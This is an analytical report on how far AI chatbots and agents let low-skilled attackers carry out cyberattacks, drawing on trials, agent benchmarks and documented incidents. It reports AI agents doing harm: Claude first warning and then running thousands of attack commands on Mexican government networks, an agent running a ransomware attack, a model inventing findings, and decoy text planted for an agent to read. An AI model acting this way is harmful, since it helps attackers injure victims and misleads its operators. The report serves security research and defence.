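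Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but the chat logs show that the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. When the AI suggested a command, people typically ran it and sent back the result within 23 seconds, and they almost never rejected a suggestion after reviewing it. The person who wrote the challenges examined some of the logs and thought these users were doing little more than passing commands and results between the AI and the computer.

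Novices did badly with the AI assistant, succeeding 27% of the time. Some of the weakest teams kept asking for a complete solution in the same conversation without adding new information, and they succeeded only 13% of the time. Novices also received 91% of the refusals, often because of how they worded their requests. One novice with no security background did much better, solving several challenges by asking the assistant to explain things and using the answers in the next request. That person said afterwards that the hardest part was not knowing what to ask.

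*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one student for almost a year. She had about six years of experience running computer systems but had never tried hacking. Using a framework that let Claude models operate security tools, she solved four of five challenges from an Austrian national contest. The study compared her with 29 people who had tried the same contest, some of whom had also used AI.

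She was often slower than they were. One beginners' challenge took her seven hours and 19 attempts, compared with averages of under two hours and about four attempts. She spent ten hours and 20 attempts on the challenge she failed, but was faster than average on two others. She reported that AI helped mainly by showing her where to start and which approaches were possible. This help resembles RAND's onboarding uplift.

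But this evidence comes from one person, who is also one of the two authors, and nobody knows how she would have done without AI. Her six years in IT also make her unrepresentative of complete beginners. The comparison times are the other competitors' recollections, and for some challenges only four people supplied them.

### The trial tested chatbots, and agents came next

One objection to RAND's trial is that it tested an outdated way of using AI. Participants had to understand a chatbot's advice, follow it and work out what had gone wrong, much of which an agent can do by itself.

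RAND tested this objection on its own challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and intervened only when a process got stuck. Human participants had almost never solved the harder challenges in the eight hours they were given, even with AI.

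This is strong evidence that the trial's results no longer reflect what a beginner can do against systems like these. Twenty dollars is a fiftieth of an amateur's budget on RAND's scale of attackers. The agent used commercially available models, so the result does not depend on restricted ones such as Mythos Preview.

The study is weaker evidence about what beginners would do, because no beginners took part. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, could tell when the agent was stuck and had set everything up. A novice might stop an agent that was about to succeed, or leave one running for hours on a system with no way in. In one case, a model saved time and money by building on what an earlier model had done to the target.

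Sperisen and colleagues go further and say it is reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. They may well be right, but the challenges only partly resemble real systems, because the designers had built in a way to break in and nobody was watching for intruders. At picoCTF, Kearns and colleagues saw some agents scan the contest's systems automatically and submit wrong answers much faster than a person could. The organisers disqualified some of those responsible, and an alert company might notice similar behaviour.

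RAND's second test also changed two things at once by using newer models and running them as agents. Tang and colleagues help separate the effects of these changes, because they gave agents the same challenges and the same three models as the human competitors. The best agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 of the 17 challenges for about $95 and would have come second in the contest. Most human teams did worse with access to the same model, so working as an agent made a large difference by itself.

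The same agent solved only three challenges when it used Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model. Newer small models are better than Haiku 3.5, but an attacker who depends on a private model running on one gaming graphics card cannot assume that an agent will make up for the model's weaknesses.

### Uplift to a person and delegation to an agent

The chatbot trial measures uplift, in which a chatbot helps a person who still has to do the task. The agent test measures delegation, in which the person chooses the goal and an agent does the work. Either can lead to a successful attack by someone who could not have managed it unaided.

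How much AI helps a person depends on what that person can understand and carry out, which is why novices in RAND's trial got stuck. If the person delegates the work to AI, the result depends mostly on the model and the software around it. Two people with very different skills might then get nearly the same result, and a person who interferes could make it worse. Schneier's argument that AI separates ability from skill is therefore mainly about delegation. RAND's trial is evidence against the argument as applied to the chatbots of 2025, while RAND's later test supports it for agents attacking undefended systems.

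Skill still has some value when an agent does most of the work. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the developers of the best agent gave it a few hints and some practical help with the five challenges it had failed. It then solved two more, enough for first place. On one of these, the agent had used up its whole budget trying to open a program that needed a screen. Someone experienced in analysing programs saw the problem, which a beginner might have missed, and told the agent to examine the code instead.

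Delegation also leaves users more dependent on the tool. By the end of Schachner and Wachter's study, the student said she could do beginner-level tasks without AI, but someone who has only handed the work to an agent may be unable to do any of it after losing access to the model.

### What a repeat trial would have to measure

A new trial would need to give some novices a chatbot, some an agent and some no AI. It should also run the agent alone with fixed instructions, and include experts using the same agent. Comparing these groups would show separately how much each kind of AI helps novices, what novices add to the agent's performance, and how much expertise matters when using the agent.

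| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Novices with a chatbot and novices without AI | Uplift to the person |
| Novices with an agent and novices without AI | The total change in what novices can achieve |
| Novices with an agent and the agent by itself | Whether the novice helps or gets in the way |
| Novices and experts with the same agent | How much skill still matters |

The novices should have to get the agent running themselves, since RAND concedes that some non-technical people would find this daunting. They should also have longer than eight hours, because even the lowest-level attackers on RAND's scale have several days. Some targets should be impossible to break into, to test whether novices know when to give up. Repeating part of the trial with models that refuse nothing and with models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card would be useful, because low-resource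 attackers can obtain both.

Sperisen and colleagues also want future tests to include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack. Defenders would make a trial more expensive, and the results would depend on their skill. But without them, a novice whose agent sets off every alarm gets the same score as one whose agent goes unnoticed.

Such a trial might not need many people to detect the main effect. If an agent raised the share of novices who finish a hard chain from 5% to 60%, about 15 people in each group would usually be enough. Detecting smaller differences, such as how much an expert adds to a good agent, would take far more people.

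The pace of AI progress may be a bigger problem for these trials than the number of participants. RAND finished its trial in January 2026, and by the time it published the trial at the end of May, agents could already solve all the challenges. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of running trials like this one. The solutions they describe include standard libraries of tasks and test systems with recorded versions. These would let researchers repeat a trial on new models without redesigning it, and tell whether a different result came from the models or from a change in the test.

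## What documented AI-assisted attacks required

In real attacks, unlike in RAND's tests, someone may be watching and the target may be impossible to break into. So although real attacks have no comparison group, they can reveal things that trials can't.

In the best-documented cases, attackers mostly got in through known flaws or with weak or stolen passwords. Where investigators could identify the AI model, it nearly always ran on a company's servers. The attackers' skill ranged from almost none to professional. Published accounts rarely mention what the AI cost.

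### Over 600 firewalls in under six weeks

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Firewalls control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, attributes the attacks to one person or a small group with low-to-medium technical skill, probably motivated by money.

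The attacker scanned for firewall management pages that had been left open to the internet, then tried common passwords. This worked on about 15 devices a day because their owners had set weak passwords and no second login step. The attacker didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls. Some of the compromised devices belonged to the same organisation, and AWS doesn't say how many devices the attacker tried.

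A firewall's configuration file contains passwords and a map of the network behind it. The attacker used these to enter internal networks and, in several cases, to copy an organisation's whole database of login credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before encrypting a victim's data, but AWS reports no ransomware.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services at every stage, including to write tools and plan attacks. The attacker once gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach more of its machines. Amazon's analysts thought that so much custom software would normally point to a well-funded development team, but the software was crude and failed on anything unusual.

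The AI couldn't make up for everything the attacker lacked. The attacker's notes record repeated failures because targets had patched the flaw, closed the service, or run a system the flaw didn't affect. When an exploit failed, the attacker couldn't fix it and moved on to an easier victim. RAND's novices got stuck in much the same way, but they had only three attack chains to work on. An attacker who uses a script to try 60,000 devices can get into 600 of them even with a 99% failure rate.

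### The Mexican government

The attack on Mexican government agencies began in late December 2025. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, investigated it and published its first findings in February 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker took 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so many of those records must be duplicates or belong to companies or people who have died.

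Accounts of the attack differ on how long it lasted and who carried it out. The February reports describe about a month of activity, while later ones describe nine agencies and an attack that lasted until mid-February. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) attributes it to a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* mentions a small group, though either could be a low-resource attacker.

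In the attack on the Mexican government, the operator sent more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which wrote attack scripts. The operator also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. TechNadu's *Claude Code Weaponized in Mexican Government Cyberattack, Exposing Roughly 195 Million Identities* reports that the attack exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities. Claude at first warned the operator about malicious intent, but then complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to a news report reproduced in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. Anthropic later banned the accounts.

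The only hint about cost is TechNadu's report that the operator had a commercial subscription to Claude. If that was one subscription at $200 a month, it would have cost $600 for the whole attack, well within the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur.

The operator's skill is harder to judge. In SC Media's *Vibe Hacking has arrived*, Vineet Edupuganti, who runs Cogent Security, points out that in about the third week the operator had to ask ChatGPT how to move through the networks. He thinks the operator probably couldn't have breached a single agency a year earlier. That is a guess, since moving between machines is one of the skills the NCSC thought would keep relying on experts, and someone with a fair amount of experience might also have asked for help with it.

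### Extortion and ransomware in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a lone operator had used Claude against 17 organisations in one month. The operator automated reconnaissance, password collection and the writing of ransom notes, as Edupuganti recounts. AI apparently didn't have to find a way into the networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on a later case, says that these intrusions began with compromised VPNs, the connections that let staff into a company's network from outside, and that people were still closely directing the work.

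Cybercrime researchers think most of the difficulty lies in running the criminal business, which includes writing ransom notes. Another extortionist had stolen data but didn't know what to do next, and asked a model for a plan. The model produced one with deadlines and pressure tactics. Edupuganti takes that case from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. His account doesn't establish whether any of the victims paid.

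Anthropic's August 2025 threat report also described someone who depended on Claude to write ransomware, then sold it to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Even RAND's amateur could have afforded the cheaper versions. The buyers didn't need an AI model or the ability to program, so a count of attackers who use AI themselves would leave them out.

### An agent that threw away the key

On 1 July 2026, the cloud security company Sysdig reported what it believed was the first ransomware attack that an AI model had run from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent entered a server through a known flaw that let outsiders run programs without logging in. The agent searched the server for passwords, then attacked a separate database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration settings and left a ransom note.

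The agent sent more than 600 distinct pieces of code in a short time, with comments explaining what each was for. When a new administrator account didn't work, the agent found a likely cause and sent a working fix 31 seconds after the failed login. Clark considers that too fast for a person, who would have had to read the error, work out the cause and write 15 lines of code.

Sysdig later clarified that a person had been involved at important points. According to McCann (2026), in *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*, a human chose the victim, set up the attack servers and supplied passwords from an earlier break-in. The agent did most of the technical work.

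The agent also mishandled the extortion. It could break into a database, but it displayed the encryption key once and never saved it or sent it anywhere, so paying wouldn't have brought the data back. Ransomware gangs depend on victims believing that payment works. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from developers' documentation, which a model could have reproduced from memory. It is also a working wallet, so Clark can't rule out that it belongs to the attacker.

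The same operator returned later in July with a proper ransomware program aimed at the files that store trained AI models. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that this version saved the key in a form its owner could recover. The first download of the program failed. The agent then wrote and revised a series of scripts to move the program out of the isolated part of the server, and had a working method in five minutes and 24 seconds.

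Sysdig couldn't see which model the agent used or how the operator had set it up. An experienced programmer might have written the better ransomware, or AI might have written that too. Clark concludes that the skill needed for ransomware has fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent". His evidence doesn't establish that, since nobody knows how much skill it took to build the agent or to obtain the passwords.

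### An operator who tried both ways

Unit 42 found a more useful comparison in the files of a Chinese-speaking attacker who calls himself a security researcher. In May 2026 he gave an AI agent a single recorded instruction. The agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's hosted service, looked for systems with a recently published flaw, downloaded a public exploit and tried it, but the targets' settings blocked the attack.

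The agent then looked for a more promising flaw without being told to. It chose a product with 25,209 installations in China, sampled about 100 of them and checked the version on roughly 40. Three were running vulnerable versions, but the exploit needed a page that could be used without logging in, and the agent found none. It tried more than 50 other targets and got into none of them.

The operator had more success working manually. He used ordinary scanning programs and exploits for other flaws to take data from three organisations and run commands on 11 more systems.

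Unit 42 describes the agent's failure as narrow because targets with weaker settings would have been open to attack. That is fair, but most attempted break-ins would succeed against weaker settings. The agent's attacks and the manual ones aren't directly comparable because they used different flaws, and the evidence covers only one session with one model. Still, the agent had the time and the public exploits, and the experienced person made the only confirmed break-ins.

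### Teenagers and first-time hackers

The strongest example of an attacker with ability but no skill is a young man in Ethiopia, the careless hacker Uren cited. He ran coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on servers he had broken into, while the two companies hosted the models. One server's owner called in the research group OALABS, which recovered more than 1,000 of the hacker's sessions with the agents.

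The attacker's instructions were vague and full of typing errors. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that in many cases Claude did the rest of the work, from researching exposed services and finding possible flaws to writing the exploit code and collecting passwords. He accessed data from at least 14 companies. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* adds that investigators learned his name because he had asked the same agent to edit his résumé.

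This is much closer to what RAND's researchers later achieved with an agent than to what RAND's novices managed with chatbots. He is only one person, and nobody tested what he could do unaided, but it is hard to argue from the session logs that he supplied the expertise. He seems to have been less successful at making money. The agent estimated how much he could earn from each company and suggested ways to earn it, but his attempt to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency failed.

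Several similar-sounding Japanese cases are weaker evidence. In December 2025, Tokyo police arrested a 17-year-old over the theft of about 7.25 million customer records from an internet café chain. He wrote his program with ChatGPT's help, according to Jiji Press' *Police Arrest 17-Yr-Old over Cyberattack on Net Cafe Operator* (2025), and told investigators that he enjoyed finding vulnerabilities. He sounds like a hobbyist who may already have known a fair amount.

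A 15-year-old whose program cancelled 46,812 accounts at an anime streaming service already knew how to program. According to Hiru News, he said he had written the code himself and turned to ChatGPT because the code ran too slowly. ChatGPT helped him finish it in another programming language. He could presumably have cancelled many accounts without ChatGPT.

Three boys aged 14 to 16 allegedly used ChatGPT to build a program that took out mobile phone contracts in other people's names. They got in with passwords and card details they had bought online. AFP's *Japanese teens arrested for using ChatGPT to create illegal phone contracts* (2025) reports that they sold at least 2,500 contracts for about ¥7.5 million, or ¥3,000 each. The program saved them a lot of typing, but it would not have worked without the stolen passwords.

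A 26-year-old fugitive in Thailand reportedly used chatbots to teach himself to hack so that he could delete his own arrest warrants from police databases. He also broke into a gaming website and caused losses of over 200,000 baht before police caught him in Phuket. OECD's *Thai Fugitive Uses AI Chatbots to Learn Hacking, Commits Cybercrimes* (2026) describes his skills as "advanced", but its summary is AI-generated, so that description deserves some caution. If the report is accurate, he is a rare example of an attacker who learned to hack from chatbots instead of having them do the hacking for him.

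### What a state group did differently

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. Because the group had state support, the campaign provides little evidence of what an amateur can do, but it does show which parts of an AI-assisted attack depend on resources.

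The group built software around Anthropic's coding agent so that the agent could carry out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Most of the tools were unsophisticated and open-source (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). Only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, so people had to check them.

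An amateur could have obtained the same model and most of the same tools. The group's advantages were in building the system and choosing the victims. It picked organisations worth spying on, while the FortiGate attacker broke into whatever was open and gave up on the rest.

The skill and resources behind a mid-2026 campaign inside Thailand's finance ministry are harder to judge. The attackers let an open-source agent explore the ministry's network without anyone approving its commands, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. They also had a previously unknown family of malware and scripts written for that ministry, which suggests more preparation than an amateur would manage. Investigators don't know how the attackers first got in and have not linked them to any known group.

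### The cases side by side

| Case | Attacker's skill | Model | Cost of the AI | Way in | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls | Low to medium | Hosted, at least two services | Unknown | Weak passwords on exposed login pages | Ran the tools and moved on when they failed | Over 600 devices; no known ransomware |
| Mexican government | Unknown | Hosted (Claude, GPT-4.1) | A subscription, price unknown | At least 20 flaws | Wrote over 1,000 prompts | 150 GB stolen |
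| Extortion, 2025 | Unknown | Hosted (Claude) | Unknown | Compromised VPNs | Directed the operation | 17 organisations hit; payments unknown |
| Ransomware seller, 2025 | Low | Hosted (Claude) | Unknown | None (sold the program to others) | Found buyers | Ransomware on sale for $400–1,200 |
| JADEPUFFER, first attack | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Known flaw, then stolen passwords | Chose the victim, set up servers, supplied passwords | 1,342 settings lost for good |
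| Ethiopian amateur | Very low | Hosted (Claude, OpenAI's agent) | Unknown | Flaws in exposed services | Gave vague instructions | Data from at least 14 companies; $4 million theft failed |
| Japanese 17-year-old | Unknown | Hosted (ChatGPT) | Unknown | Unknown | Built the program with AI | 7.25 million records taken |
| DeepSeek operator | Experienced | Hosted (DeepSeek) | Unknown | Known flaws | All the successful attacks | None by the agent; 3 data thefts and 11 other systems by hand |
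| State espionage | State-backed team | Hosted (Claude) | Unknown | Flaws that the agent found | Chose about 30 targets, made key decisions, checked results | A few successful intrusions |

The cost column is nearly empty, but the gap matters less than it seems to because these attackers used services that ordinary customers can afford. Some criminals don't pay at all, since stolen login details let them run a model at somebody else's expense. Check Point's 2026 report on AI security describes a campaign in which attackers stole AI login details from more than 30,000 exposed configuration files, according to Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers*.

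The gaps in the skill column are more serious, because the argument over ability and skill depends on it. Only the Ethiopian case combines a clearly unskilled attacker, a detailed record and several successful break-ins. The next closest is the FortiGate case, where the attacker had more skill and easier targets. Check Point's report also quotes a member of a ransomware group that had used AI to build its management software in three days. He warned the others that "you still need to understand what you are doing".

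### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Individual cases can't show what attackers usually do with AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated checks and Anthropic's investigators found the accounts. The researchers chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail to classify what the users had done.

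For each account, Anthropic summarised the activity and matched it to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. It then gave the user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the person posed, how much the model had contributed and how much harm had resulted or could have. Anthropic also caught the users, chose the sample and designed the score itself. The score measures how worrying a case looks, so a user can score highly without having broken into anything.

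About 67% of these 832 people used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. That fits the estimate by Google's experts that preparing the malicious program is the most expensive part of a major attack. The 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832.

The share of users whom Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain this 23-point rise, because the margin of error on the difference would be around seven points if each half contained about 416 accounts.

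However, changes in which users Anthropic caught could explain the rise. The ratio of riskier to less risky accounts went from about 0.5 to 1.3. If Anthropic had become two and a half times better at catching and documenting riskier users relative to the others, the share of riskier accounts would have risen this much even if attackers had not changed what they were doing. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. They also saw more low- and mid-skill users asking for help during live operations, which better detection alone doesn't obviously explain. But the changes they report in particular techniques are modest. For example, searching a victim's network for user accounts became 8.9% more common, and phishing became 8.6% less common.

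They also say that the number of people using AI for attacks is growing. A rising share of riskier users can't show that, because the share could rise while that number fell.

In the study, a user's technical sophistication was only weakly related to the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, which when squared means that differences in skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in how risky the users otherwise looked. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* took the study as evidence that AI now does advanced work for less capable people.

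Skill may well matter, but Anthropic had to judge it largely from how people used Claude and what Claude produced for them. An expert in a hurry can write prompts as short and sloppy as a beginner's, and Claude can produce professional-looking code for a beginner. Errors like these would weaken the correlation even if skill mattered a lot.

### Attackers with their own models

Investigators found no attacker running a model on their own modest hardware in any of these cases. People in the security industry suspect this happens. The training organisation SANS says attackers are "likely already" using open-weight models to avoid the restrictions on commercial ones, but gives no example of an attack.

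In the closest known case, on 12 June 2026, Sysdig saw an attacker run an automated hacking tool on a model server that its owner had left open to the internet. Independent researchers have counted about 175,000 such servers in more than 130 countries. An attacker who finds a good one can use a private model without paying for a graphics card or electricity.

OpenAI suspected something similar in a propaganda campaign that involved no break-in. ChatGPT refused to help a user plan the campaign, but the user returned a few weeks later with a report suggesting the campaign had gone ahead. OpenAI thought the user had probably switched to Chinese models on local machines, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

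A better-documented example comes from defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators examine the attack, so the investigators ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead, according to SANS. GLM-5.2 is far too large for a gaming graphics card, so this example doesn't show what a small private model can do.

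Attackers may prefer hosted models. Campus Technology reports that Check Point found many attackers who tried running their own models considered them less capable and harder to operate. This is to be expected given the hardware limits.

Such attacks may also happen without anyone recognising them. When an attacker runs a model privately, no provider has a record of the requests. The victim's records may contain code that looks AI-written, as in the JADEPUFFER attack, without showing which model wrote it or where the model ran. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* notes that much of the hardware running exposed open models is in people's homes, where the usual ways of governing cloud services don't work well.

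The effect on the record could be large. If a share *s* of attackers use private models, and attackers with hosted models are *k* times as likely to come to light, then

share of known cases with a private model = *s* ÷ [*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)]

Suppose one attacker in five uses a private model and *k* is 10. With these invented numbers, private models would appear in only about 2% of known cases, and a list of ten known cases would have a 78% chance of including none. A list without private models is therefore weak evidence that nobody attacks this way.

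### How the cases came to light

Careless mistakes exposed several of these attackers. The FortiGate attacker left plans, passwords and victims' data on a server that anyone could read, and investigators found the attackers of the Thai ministry in the same way. The DeepSeek operator was more careful and deleted his exploits after use, but his agent started a file server in the wrong folder and made his entire workspace public.

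The documented cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers. Beginners are more likely to be careless, so these cases may overstate the share of AI-assisted hacking done by amateurs. An expert who uses a model to save time and cleans up afterwards may never appear in a report, or may appear in one that doesn't mention AI. Agents can also make a careful person careless, as happened to the DeepSeek operator.

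Each kind of investigator also sees only part of the evidence. Anthropic sees what people ask Claude but often can't tell what happened to the victim. Sysdig saw the JADEPUFFER attack from the first server, which seems to have been a decoy, since Clark mentions text planted there for the agent to read. Police see only the people they catch. Police and the press also have more reason to mention that a teenager used ChatGPT than that one used a search engine.

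Most of the companies reporting these attacks sell security products or AI models, and their announcements often claim a "first". Outsiders can't always check these claims. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign included none of the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers, and Check Point Research notes that independent researchers disputed the report for that reason. The evidence for the Mexican and Ethiopian cases is stronger, because investigators recovered detailed records of what the attackers had done.

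## Older automated tools and easy weaknesses

Some attackers in the documented cases might have managed much the same break-ins with older tools. For example, the attacker behind the 600 firewall break-ins tried common passwords on exposed login pages, which takes only a short script.

### What the older tools did

A traditional scanner automates the search for weaknesses. It follows the links on a website, finds forms and other places that accept input, sends them prepared requests and reports any reply that suggests a flaw. These scanners are fast and easy to start, but they don't take a website's purpose into account. *WebMaze* (2026), which describes a way to trap AI-based scanners with decoys, notes that traditional scanners often fail to reach pages that open only after several steps in the right order. An AI-based scanner can recognise a login form, sign in and explore the pages behind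 it.

Attackers who know about a flaw still need an exploit for it, and many exploits are free. *Attributing Hacks* (2016) describes how exploits for websites typically become public. A skilled hacker finds one and keeps it private while there are plenty of vulnerable sites to attack. When those run low, the hacker sells the exploit or publishes it for prestige. It then turns up in popular kits, which unskilled attackers, known as script kiddies, use on the sites that are still vulnerable.

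Attackers with money could buy exploits instead of waiting for free ones. In *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) describes infiltrating a prominent Russian cybercrime market to study this trade. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) reports that most exploits there went on sale about four months after the flaw became public, and that sellers got faster over the years.

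Criminals could also buy computers that someone else had already broken into. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley reports in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) that sellers charged about $100 to $180 per thousand machines in developed countries, or less than 20 cents each.

| Product | What it automated | What the attacker still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Looking for known kinds of weakness | Check which findings were real, then exploit them |
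| Published exploit | Breaking in through one particular flaw | Find systems with that flaw and adapt the exploit to them |
| Rented attack service | Running and maintaining the attack software | Choose victims and make use of the result |
| Access bought from another criminal | The break-in itself | Move through the network, take something valuable and get paid |

Unskilled attackers often got stuck when they had to adapt an exploit. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) notes that an attacker may have to modify an exploit to fit the target's system, or build a new attack if nothing in the collection matches. Older tools couldn't do this because they only ran the steps written into them. An AI agent can read an error message and try something else, as the JADEPUFFER agent did when its new administrator account failed. But the firewall attacker also had AI and still gave up whenever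 an exploit didn't work.

### Two criminals and 100,000 passwords

The 2016 attack on Uber shows how much harm people could do without AI and with very little hacking. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) recounts how two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that checked which leaked passwords opened private storage on GitHub, a site where companies keep their software code. More than 100,000 of the passwords worked.

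The pair made a spreadsheet of the organisations that the passwords belonged to and sorted it by how popular each company's website was. Uber came top. The attackers took data on about 57 million riders and drivers, and the US government later prosecuted Uber's security chief over his handling of the breach.

The two criminals had used only one other set of passwords by the time police arrested them, leaving unused more than 99.99% of the working passwords they had found. Sanabria concludes that there were far more easy targets than attackers with time to exploit them. The criminals had bought the one piece of technical skill they needed but lacked labour. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Sanabria worried that AI would supply that labour.

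### GPT-4 against two scanners

Researchers first compared an AI agent with older tools when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 known flaws in open-source software, rebuilt the vulnerable systems in isolation, and gave an agent the public description of each flaw. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 with GPT-4, but none with GPT-3.5 or any of eight open models. Two widely used security tools also exploited none.

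The comparison behind these results was lopsided, though people often quote them as proof that AI had far surpassed older tools. The agent's 87% success rate includes every flaw it exploited at least once in five attempts, while a single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. Fang and colleagues couldn't run the two security tools on several of the flaws, for instance because the flaw was in a programming package instead of a website. They also say these tools can't exploit flaws by themselves.

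The agent also had a description of each flaw, while a scanner has to discover flaws itself. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws, down from 13. The scanners exploited none, so a lead of one could easily be luck. The experiment does show that a model could work out an attack from a description written for people, which the older tools could not do.

GPT-4 was also cheap, at an average of $3.52 per attempt. With a 40% success rate, each successful exploit cost $8.80. Fang and colleagues estimated that a human expert would cost $25 per flaw, assuming half an hour of work at $50 an hour. They didn't time any experts on these flaws, so the human figure is a rough guess.

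In *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), Happe and Cito of TU Wien argue that models are good at this work because breaking into company networks is often a matter of recognising patterns. More than 90% of the world's thousand largest companies manage their user accounts with the same Microsoft system, so a mistake seen in one network is likely to turn up in another. Scanners detect a pattern only if it looks the way their developers expected, but models can also recognise approximate matches.

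Older tools and AI models also work well together. Happe and Cito describe an early 2025 experiment in which researchers gave models a simpler way to operate attack tools. The change let smaller models attack networks successfully and improved the results of larger ones. Good conventional tools may therefore help an attacker with a small private model more than one with a frontier model, because the tools do the parts that the small model gets wrong.

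### Agents against professional testers

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a far more realistic comparison in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. They had ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents test a university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines in use. Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Each person and agent had about ten hours and an ordinary student account.

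The university already scanned this network for flaws every month and set deadlines for fixing them. Even so, each of the ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system, and together they found 49 different flaws. Some of these may have been flaws that a scan had reported but nobody had fixed yet.

The professionals used automated tools too, and then checked the results by hand. The weaker ones trusted the tools too much and missed things.

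The researchers built their own agent system, ARTEMIS, in which one model supervises many others and a separate component checks their findings. They scored every participant on how serious the flaws were and how hard they were to find and exploit. The best version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 reports were correct.

| Participant | Score | Correct reports | Cost per hour |
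|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | 13 of 13 | about $60 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 95.2 | 9 of 11 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 | $18 |
| OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 | not reported |
| Weakest professional | 25.4 | 3 of 3 | about $60 |

The second-place result and the price of $18 an hour belong to different versions, although the study's summary mentions them close together. The version that came second cost about as much as hiring a person. The $18 version came seventh out of 15, level with a middling professional, and nearly half its reports were wrong.

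The scoring rewarded difficult attacks, whereas real attackers (and most professional testers) prefer easy ones. This doesn't seem to have raised the AI's rank, because the better version of ARTEMIS would also have come second if scored on seriousness alone. But with one run per version and ten people, small differences in rank mean little. The university's staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious activity that they would normally have blocked, which helped both the people and the agents.

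Other agents did much worse with similar models. They mostly reported the kind of flaw a scanner finds, sometimes with one extra step, and Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. So in 2025, a frontier model without a well-designed system around it gave someone little more than a scanner did on a live network. Anyone can now use such a system, because Lin and colleagues have published ARTEMIS for defenders to use.

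ARTEMIS struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to control some Windows machines through a web page, but ARTEMIS found only minor problems with that page and moved on. Working without a browser helped it on another server, where the professionals gave up because modern browsers wouldn't load the outdated web page, but ARTEMIS got in.

When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. GPT-4 had also done well once it had a description of the flaw. So on ordinary systems, the hard part for these agents was noticing the flaw. Researchers found the reverse with well-defended browsers, where weaker models can often recognise a flaw but not exploit it. Low-resource attackers mostly go after ordinary systems, so an agent that searches persistently may be more useful to them than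 one that builds sophisticated exploits.

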